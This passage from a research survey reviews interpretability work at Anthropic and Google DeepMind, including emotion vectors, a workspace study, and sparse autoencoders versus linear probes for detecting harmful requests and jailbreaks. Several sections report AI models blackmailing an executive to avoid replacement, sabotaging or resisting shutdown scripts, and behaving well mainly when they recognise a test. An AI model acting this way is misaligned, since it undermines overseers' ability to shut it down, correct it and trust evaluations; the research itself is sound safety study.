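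Labels can also be wrong. Addition problems are unusually good for checking them, because researchers can plot whether a latent is active for each pair of two-digit numbers. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. They had labeled one latent as representing any sum ending in 5, but it detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They suspect that labels for vaguer concepts, such as kinds of refusal, are worse.

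Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. Some of that agreement may be nearly forced. In a broader test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be right about the broad steps of a computation but unreliable about long chains of individual latents.

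Lindsey and colleagues conclude that if researchers used the method to look for dangerous reasoning and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed it.

### Emotion vectors and a larger set of tests

Two of Anthropic's 2026 studies still emphasise detailed cases and interventions, but they use simpler tools and count more of their results. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

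Anthropic's researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vector could reflect something about the stories other than the emotion, so they recorded activations on emotionally neutral text and removed the main directions of variation in those activations from the vector. They also compared two nearly identical prompts, in which a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, which suggests it responds to the meaning of the situation.

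The team asked the model to choose between 64 activities in every possible pairing and calculated a preference score for each. They then steered the model with an emotion vector on half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift closely followed how strongly each vector had correlated with the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85). This is a firmer test than a single successful intervention, because r would have been low if the earlier correlations had predicted the effects of steering poorly.

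The team also tested the vectors in a fictional scenario in which Claude, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, while the same amount of steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also lowered the rate, so a generally negative mood does not explain the effect of "desperate". These figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the released one recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

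Sofroniew and colleagues also report a failed attempt to train a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker was talking about something else. On held-out dialogues, the classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. Before trusting these scores, the team looked at the ordinary documents that activated the classifier most, as Olah and Jermyn had recommended. The documents had little emotional content, and the team concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

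The study establishes that the vectors influence behaviour (strength 2) across many more cases than the poem study did, but it does not trace how the model computes "desperate" or how desperation leads to blackmail (strength 3). Because it began with a list of emotion words, it was also less likely to find the kind of unexpected mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues valued.

### The workspace study and its comparisons

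The second study borrows global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and people can report and reason about that part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts a plan about where to go shopping with the control of posture and breathing, which mostly goes unnoticed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that Claude has something that works similarly, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

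Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer would affect the model's final layer at the same token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model say at some point. Each word also has its own vector, which researchers can add, remove or swap for another. The part of an activation that a few of these word vectors can reproduce lies in the "J-space".

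The team used this tool to repeat the rhyme experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a first line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced the "fight" vector with the one for "light", Claude wrote "the morning light". The evidence for planning therefore no longer depends on one model or on the quality of a transcoder.

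Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step. One asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. With replacements chosen at random from the same category, swaps produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also checked whether the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some trace of "8", by comparing swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at clearly earlier layers, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number.

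The team also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built vectors for concepts without using the lens and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then swapped each part separately in two tasks. In the naming task, Claude thought of an item in a category and named it. In the reasoning task, it answered questions like the one about the spider.

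| What the researchers exchanged | Naming: new item among the top five outputs | Reasoning: matching answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the reasoning task. The naming result is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The reasoning result is more informative, because the model never states the intermediate concept. The last row suggests that even the part outside the J-space works mainly by bringing the concept back into it.

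The theory also predicts where an intervention should have no effect. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same thing happened across eight passages. An intervention that merely disrupted the model would probably have damaged the continuation too.

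The 2025 papers included some comparisons, for example between cross-layer transcoders and individual neurons. The workspace study compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, an older and simpler tool that applies the model's final scoring step directly to earlier layers. In this comparison, the logit lens captured much of the same structure, though less reliably, especially in early layers. Outside criticism also shaped the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that it was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions.

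The study also reports failures. To test whether different computations could all use the same word vector, the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 192 trials. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them. As with the poems that had no latent for a planned word, the researchers could not tell whether the model lacked the mechanism or their tool had missed it.

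## Google DeepMind: sparse autoencoders tested against a linear probe

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its two main goals, according to a progress update that year, were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free set of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models, because the cost of training a full set was holding back research outside industry. In March 2025, the team reported that an ordinary linear probe had detected harmful requests better than SAEs, and that it would put less effort into SAE research.

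### Why the team wanted a practical task

The team had been judging SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recalled in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* learning little from this in the first half of 2024. A better score could mean that the latents matched the model's own concepts more closely or only that the SAE had improved at its training task, and nobody could check which without ground truth.

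Smith and colleagues accepted the kind of evidence that Olah and Jermyn defend. They saw far more structure in SAE latents than chance would produce, but they did not think this showed how well SAEs work. Anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, will find active latents that don't quite fit any clear explanation.

The team was also willing to give up the hope that SAEs would find a model's true concepts. An approximate understanding of the computation might be enough to explain a strange failure, or to tell whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. If approximate understanding will one day be enough for tasks like these, it should already help with some easier downstream task, so the researchers looked for one on which they could run well-built baselines. They would have been encouraged even if the SAE only came close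 to the baseline, as long as it used a noticeably different method. If it did worse than that, the task could still serve as a benchmark for later SAEs.

### The prediction

The Google DeepMind researchers wanted a task with an objective score that other people cared about and on which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training.

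A classifier can pick up three kinds of pattern from its training data. Noise is accidental patterns in the particular training examples, and it disappears in new examples from the same source. Spurious correlations, such as a formatting habit common to one dataset, hold throughout that source but fail elsewhere. The true signal comes from harmful intent itself and holds everywhere. With enough data, a classifier learns to ignore noise, so its performance on unfamiliar prompts depends on whether it relies on the true signal or on spurious correlations.

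An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it has a weight for every number in the activation and can combine many weak cues, including spurious ones. A k-sparse probe can use only k latents. Smith and colleagues assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each concept. A sparse probe would then have to rely on the most important concepts. The team expected the dense probe to do at least as well as the sparse probes on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from labels, but thought the sparse probes would generalize better to unfamiliar ones.

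### Harmful requests in new disguises

The experiment used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with activations from layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and questions. The labels were based on what the user wanted, so a harmful request was labeled harmful even if the model complied with it.

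To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text, such as a role-play scenario, meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The researchers also turned alarming text into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. A probe that reacted only to dangerous vocabulary would misclassify these harmless requests.

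The out-of-distribution (OOD) set used different prompt sources, jailbreaks and harmless rewrites from the training set. Its prompts came from a second collection of harmful requests, an internal chat dataset, and a benchmark of alarming-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The training set used four jailbreaks, and the OOD set used two others. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones. The harmless rewrites in the OOD set asked for synonyms or for the same text in capitals. The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 OOD examples.

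After disappointing early results, the team suspected that its SAEs' training data had put them at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind had trained the original chat SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. The researchers trained new SAEs on real chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so they used finetuning, which was quicker. Adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

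The researchers chose the k latents for a sparse probe whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts. They also tried a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then refitted the remaining weights without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results.

### What the probes scored

The dense probe was almost perfect, even on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. A single latent did much worse and could not fit the training set, although the best one from a finetuned SAE came close to the dense probe on some OOD tests. With more latents, the sparse probes became nearly perfect on in-distribution prompts. The post is inconsistent about how many latents this took. Its summary gives about 20, but its results section describes 5 or more as enough to close most of the gap.

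The sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe could use every number in the reconstruction, so any loss in performance had to come from the SAE, not from a limit on the number of latents.

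| Prompts | AUROC of dense probe on activations | Loss when using the original SAE's reconstructions | Loss when using a finetuned SAE's reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Held out, same sources | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| OOD | about 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The losses are presumably in AUROC, the only score the post reports for these probes, though it gives no unit. If so, on the OOD prompts the dense probe ranks about 1 in 1,000 harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 49 in 1,000 for the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions.

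The loss was more than 25 times as large on the OOD prompts as on held-out prompts from the training sources. On familiar prompts, many cues separate harmful from harmless, so a probe can lose some of them and still work well. Several of those cues fail when the sources and disguises change, and the probe must then rely on the rest. The contrast suggests that the SAE discarded some of the information that carries over to new kinds of prompt. Alternatively, the reconstructions may have kept that information, but the probe gave it too little weight because easier cues were enough in training. Training a probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

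The dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse SAE probe could at best have tied it. The result is still informative because the team would have been satisfied with a near tie, and the sparse probe fell short of that. The result also establishes strength 1 for harmful intent in this model, but not strength 2, because the comparison involved no interventions.

### The question mark in the training data

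SAEs did help the researchers prepare the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. They removed this and other formatting differences, and doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

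This success biases the main comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe trained on data that the SAE had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, the probe would presumably have learned the same false cues and done worse on the OOD prompts. But the researchers might have found the problem without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues exposed similar flaws by searching ordinary text for the passages that most strongly activate a linear probe. Smith and colleagues also point out that an SAE on one model can help to clean data for another, because the flaws are in the data.

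Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show how badly a probe can fail when its training data has such flaws. They also used Alpaca for harmless prompts and tested on HarmBench, but they did not remove differences in phrasing before training. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. Accuracy often fell sharply on new datasets, and one probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. The team then made malicious prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these as harmless. Accuracy rose to 83–100% after the team paraphrased the harmless versions, which shows that the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing.

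### How far the near-perfect score carries

Smith and colleagues trained on cleaner data that included harmless requests quoting harmful text, which may be why their dense probe did so much better. The two studies also used different metrics. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cut-off, while Smith and colleagues report AUROC, which depends only on ranking. If a probe scores every harmful prompt in a new dataset between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one below 0.2, its AUROC is 1, but it flags nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

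*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this problem in practice. A cut-off chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Both kinds of probe scored lower in a broader test, but the dense probe still did better than the SAE probe. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and repeatedly trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. A dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. The equivalent probe on SAE latents scored 0.838. The dense probe used activations from layer 31 and the SAE used layer 27, but this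 is unlikely to explain the difference, because dense probes did about equally well at both layers. The March 2025 result therefore looks more reliable as a ranking of the two methods than as an estimate of how well a probe would work on real traffic.

Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini, its commercial model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. They developed new designs that handle long prompts but only partly solve the problems posed by jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

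### Why the sparse probes may have lost

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for the failure and suspect that several are true at once.

Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case a sparse probe would lack the latents it needs to detect it, even with a perfect SAE that had one latent for every concept the model uses. The researchers offer two interpretations. One is that the method has a fundamental problem if people want to find concepts like harmful intent and good SAEs do not isolate them. The other is that the problem lies with the concept, which is vague and depends on the values of whoever labels the data, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalises so well.

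The model may instead use a few simple concepts that the SAE fails to learn cleanly. One known fault of this kind is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept does not activate in cases that a more specific latent already covers. A third possibility is that the dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the available latents. If either explanation is right, better SAEs could improve the results. The losses from reconstruction and the partial improvement from finetuning support both explanations, but neither result shows which fault is responsible.

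Finally, the SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal. Limiting the number of latents would then not steer a probe toward the right ones. The question-mark latent is an example, and Fomin's results suggest that such latents are common. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time using latents and 89% using raw activations. Fomin also checked how much of each latent's weight in the probe remained when a dataset was left out. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents depended on particular datasets. Removing such latents by hand might make sparse probes work better, but Smith and colleagues had already removed from the data the spurious patterns they could find.

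Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubted that even a perfect SAE would have passed the test. Marks thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not specific to SAEs. Smith and colleagues were also no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Nanda replied that a narrow defeat would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap meant the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason. These positions are compatible. The result is evidence against using SAEs for this job, but weaker evidence about how faithfully they describe the model.

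### Scoring latents by how often they fire

In the same post, Callum McDougall raised a problem with automated scores like those in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a written explanation. Google DeepMind's version is the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers usually rate an SAE by averaging over all its latents:

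uniform score = (1/M) Σ sᵢ

Here M is the number of latents and sᵢ is the score of latent i. This average gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same importance as one that fires on every second token. McDougall recommended also weighting each score by ωᵢ, the share of tokens on which the latent fires:

frequency-weighted score = Σ ωᵢsᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

An extreme example shows how far the uniform and frequency-weighted scores can differ. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 latents. Of these, 96,000 each respond to one particular pair of tokens, fire on one token in a million, and score 1. The other 4,000 do essentially all of the reconstruction of activations. Each fires on half of all tokens, and nobody can interpret them, so they score 0. The uniform score is 0.96, but the frequency-weighted score is about 0.00005, because almost none of the latents active on a random token are interpretable.

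The choice of average affected the team's own comparisons. Many SAEs contain latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and often seem meaningless. The standard penalty for the type of SAE the team used, λ Σ ωᵢ, depends only on the total firing rate and does nothing to discourage a few very busy latents. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried a different one:

λ Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

With ω₀ set to 0.1, the penalty rises by a tenth for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and becomes six times as large for one that fires on 50%. The change largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Uniform scores showed no clear pattern across SAE designs, but the new SAEs tended to have better frequency-weighted scores than those with the standard penalty.

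The researchers were not sure they had improved anything. The penalty might have split each frequently active latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret, and some frequently active latents may represent something real that nobody yet understands. They had not tested the new SAEs on probing or steering.

### The decision to move on

Smith and colleagues found the probing result disheartening, but they say it would not have changed their plans on its own. Other groups had recently reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods or gave disappointing results in other kinds of probing, in steering, and in making models forget chosen knowledge. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deception. SAEs did better in some studies, including an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage,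 but Smith and colleagues considered most of the clear successes niche or contrived. They reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. Nanda later added that team members disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved.

The team deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs and turned to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The dense probe's success also influenced Nanda, who described becoming "a big convert to probes" in a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

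Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where researchers do not yet know which concept to look for. *Position* (2025), which defends SAEs, makes the same distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a much larger set of SAEs and transcoders, covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used two ideas from the March experiments in *Gemma Scope 2*: they finetuned the chat versions on the models' own replies and penalised latents that fire too often. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental SAE research was no longer a priority and offered the new set as a tool for other researchers.

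## Google DeepMind: proxy tasks and the simplest method first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which draws a general rule from the team's year of work on SAEs. Nanda and colleagues concluded that interpretability researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their claims on an objective task that can prove them wrong, and that they should try the simplest methods on that task first.

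### Choosing the task

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well. Researchers can't experiment on future systems, so the team works towards this in two steps. It first picks a "North Star", a smaller goal that would bring the ultimate one closer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. In this example, the researchers might find a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, and try to stop that detection from affecting its behaviour.

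Success at a good proxy task should convince the researchers that they are closer to their larger goal, the North Star. An SAE's reconstruction error does not meet this standard, because nobody could say how low it had to be for the SAE to be useful. The larger goal matters because an objective task can show that a finding is true but not that it is important.

Researchers may start without a proxy task and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, preferably in a setting that resembles future systems, such as real cases of deceptive behaviour. The team aims to see signs of progress within two weeks. When the period ends, the researchers look for a task that their finding helps with. If they find none, they can extend the period once, but should then move on.

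The final evidence should also make sense without interpretability concepts. Nanda and colleagues compare two results about a model's awareness of being tested. In the first, an SAE latent has causal effects and its examples seem to be about testing. In the second, steering with a vector built from test-related prompts makes the model blackmail someone more often. They consider the second better evidence. For the Arabic-script latent, the same reasoning would give more weight to the observations about the model's output than to the latent's correlation with a Unicode-based score.

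The team calls its preference for simple techniques "method minimalism". Researchers start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They design something more complex only when these fail, and then compare it with the simple methods. Added complexity brings more settings to tune and more places for bugs. What counts as simple depends on the tools at hand, so a group that already has cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard technique. The team also no longer believes studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour.

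### Claims about methods and claims about models

Under the rule, the evidence a project needs depends on what it contributes. Researchers who claim that a technique detects deception, for example, are proposing a method and have to compare it with other ways of detecting deception. An explanation of a phenomenon in a model doesn't have to beat a rival technique, but researchers do have to derive a non-trivial prediction from it and show that the prediction comes true.

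In a project the team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found SAE latents that seemed to indicate whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. If that interpretation was right, steering with the latents should change whether the model tried to answer questions. Steering did make the model invent facts where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Many other vectors could disrupt a model's answers in this way, but Nanda and colleagues find the result informative because Obeso and Ferrando found the latents without reference to whether the model refused to answer.

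In another project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over an earlier step. The base model could also backtrack when given the word "Wait", so the researchers suspected that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers needed baselines to judge the combined model's performance, but they didn't have to show that their way of comparing the two models was better than others.

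A claim about a method therefore has to reach strength 5, while strength 2 can be enough for a claim about a model. The team no longer pursues strength 4, a complete account. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), Google DeepMind judges that interpretability gives good qualitative insights but is weak on completeness and precision, and it chooses goals that don't require high-confidence explanations.

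### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

One of those goals is to find out whether a model that has done something harmful was scheming or merely confused. The team practised on a case from *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described models that sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish an assigned task. The sabotage could be a sign of a drive to survive.

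Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model runs a command to fetch each of several maths problems and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the machine down. If the model runs it, it can never submit its answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it ran the command as its next action, so looking around first counted as a failure.

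The model complied with a shutdown in 7% of runs when nothing mentioned one in advance, and in 84% when the user told it beforehand to allow one. The researchers read the chain of thought in the remaining runs, and each time the model had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. They concluded that the resistance came from confusion over which instruction took priority, and predicted that it would stop if they removed the conflict.

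| Situation | Immediate compliance (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| User says in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| User adds that this takes priority over other instructions | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three situations.

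The reworded prompt changed two things. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so they also told it to keep running the command. That addition may explain some of the rise from 84% to 100%. The last row does not have this problem, because the researchers went back to the original wording and changed only the timing of the shutdown.

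The team used the chain of thought to form a hypothesis and the reworded prompts to test it. The test matters because a model's written reasoning can mislead. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described models that gave inconsistent answers when the two items in a comparison were swapped, and each time wrote reasoning that supported the answer without mentioning the order. Nanda also said the investigation ended there because the simplest method had worked, which was "slightly embarrassing" for more elaborate techniques.

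The result explains the behaviour in this environment, but it does not show that the models have no preference for survival. In 89% of the runs where Gemini resisted despite the advance instruction, it generated text questioning whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. If it did not treat the threat as real, telling it that it would be wiped was a weak test of such a preference. Google DeepMind concludes only that the environment is too sensitive to wording to provide much evidence of a survival drive.

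Palisade had less success with rewording. Some models still resisted shutdown when its strongest prompt told them that allowing it took priority over "literally any other instruction". Palisade's prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tested them in its own environment. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, confirms that the strength, clarity and position of the instruction affect whether models resist. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which usually holds a developer's standing instructions.

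A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the team had answered the wrong question. The commenter argued that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths problems is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, and a clear instruction merely outweighs that reasoning. The team replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the first was enough to explain the data. The experiment supports that narrower explanation, but it can't show how worrying such resistance is.

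### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's favourite example of its rule comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. It might have behaved well only because it noticed this.

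Anthropic's researchers selected 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten came from SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". For the other four, they took the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

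All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though most caused misbehaviour in only 1–5% or none. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour, so the effect was not simply the result of a strong disturbance to the model.

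Nanda and colleagues say that here interpretability researchers repaired an evaluation that had stopped working, though they only partly understood the model. They also stress that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it, despite the effort the field had put into them. However, Anthropic had not designed the experiment to test which method was better. It standardised the length of the SAE directions but not of the prompt-based ones, and tuned the steering strengths by hand. In a separate test with longer conversations, one SAE latent and one pair of prompts both stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour.

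Nanda and colleagues write that steering revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". That was the highest result from 14 directions on one set of scenarios, and it rests on 8 cases in 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the rate rose from zero to only a few per cent, and on scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. Anthropic also could not rule out that its vectors captured both awareness of tests and something about ethical behaviour, in which case steering would have directly made the model less ethical. Anthropic concluded, more cautiously, that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It noted that even after steering, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

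The North Star has stayed relevant, and Anthropic included the same kind of steering experiment in a later system card. In 2026, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Using the task only as a last check

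The evaluation-awareness project did not follow Google DeepMind's procedure. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran it, told Nanda and colleagues that objective tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful during the research. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more.

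Choosing the vector by a measured target could have misled the researchers here. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would probably have found one that simply caused misbehaviour, and they could not have used the misbehaviour rate to learn about the unsteered model. Choosing a vector for suppressing talk of tests would not have been enough either, because several vectors did that completely without leading to blackmail.

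Another of Lindsey's projects, led by Christina Lu, began by asking what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. The team explored for a month or two before it found a direction that seemed to represent the character. It arrived at objective questions only after that, such as whether holding the model at a high value along that direction makes it harder to jailbreak. Under a strict two-week limit, the project might have ended too early. Nanda and colleagues accept this approach for Lindsey's team, which has good research judgment and early access to new models, where almost any investigation may find something. They doubt that many other researchers have these advantages.

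### Objections to the rule

A proxy may stop tracking the goal once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend continually looking for ways the proxy could fail to track the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when it fails. These checks depend on the researchers' judgment, since nobody can yet measure the goal directly. For some problems, the team prefers to wait until better proxies exist.

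In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected that planning for impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before they had developed them. The team replied that this might be true, and that its own members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But it thinks many researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher choosing a project should probably pick a pragmatic one. It also described the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to continue.

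Others defended the older ambition more directly. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responds to the post with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. Nanda and colleagues don't want such research to stop, but would judge it by its results on tasks.

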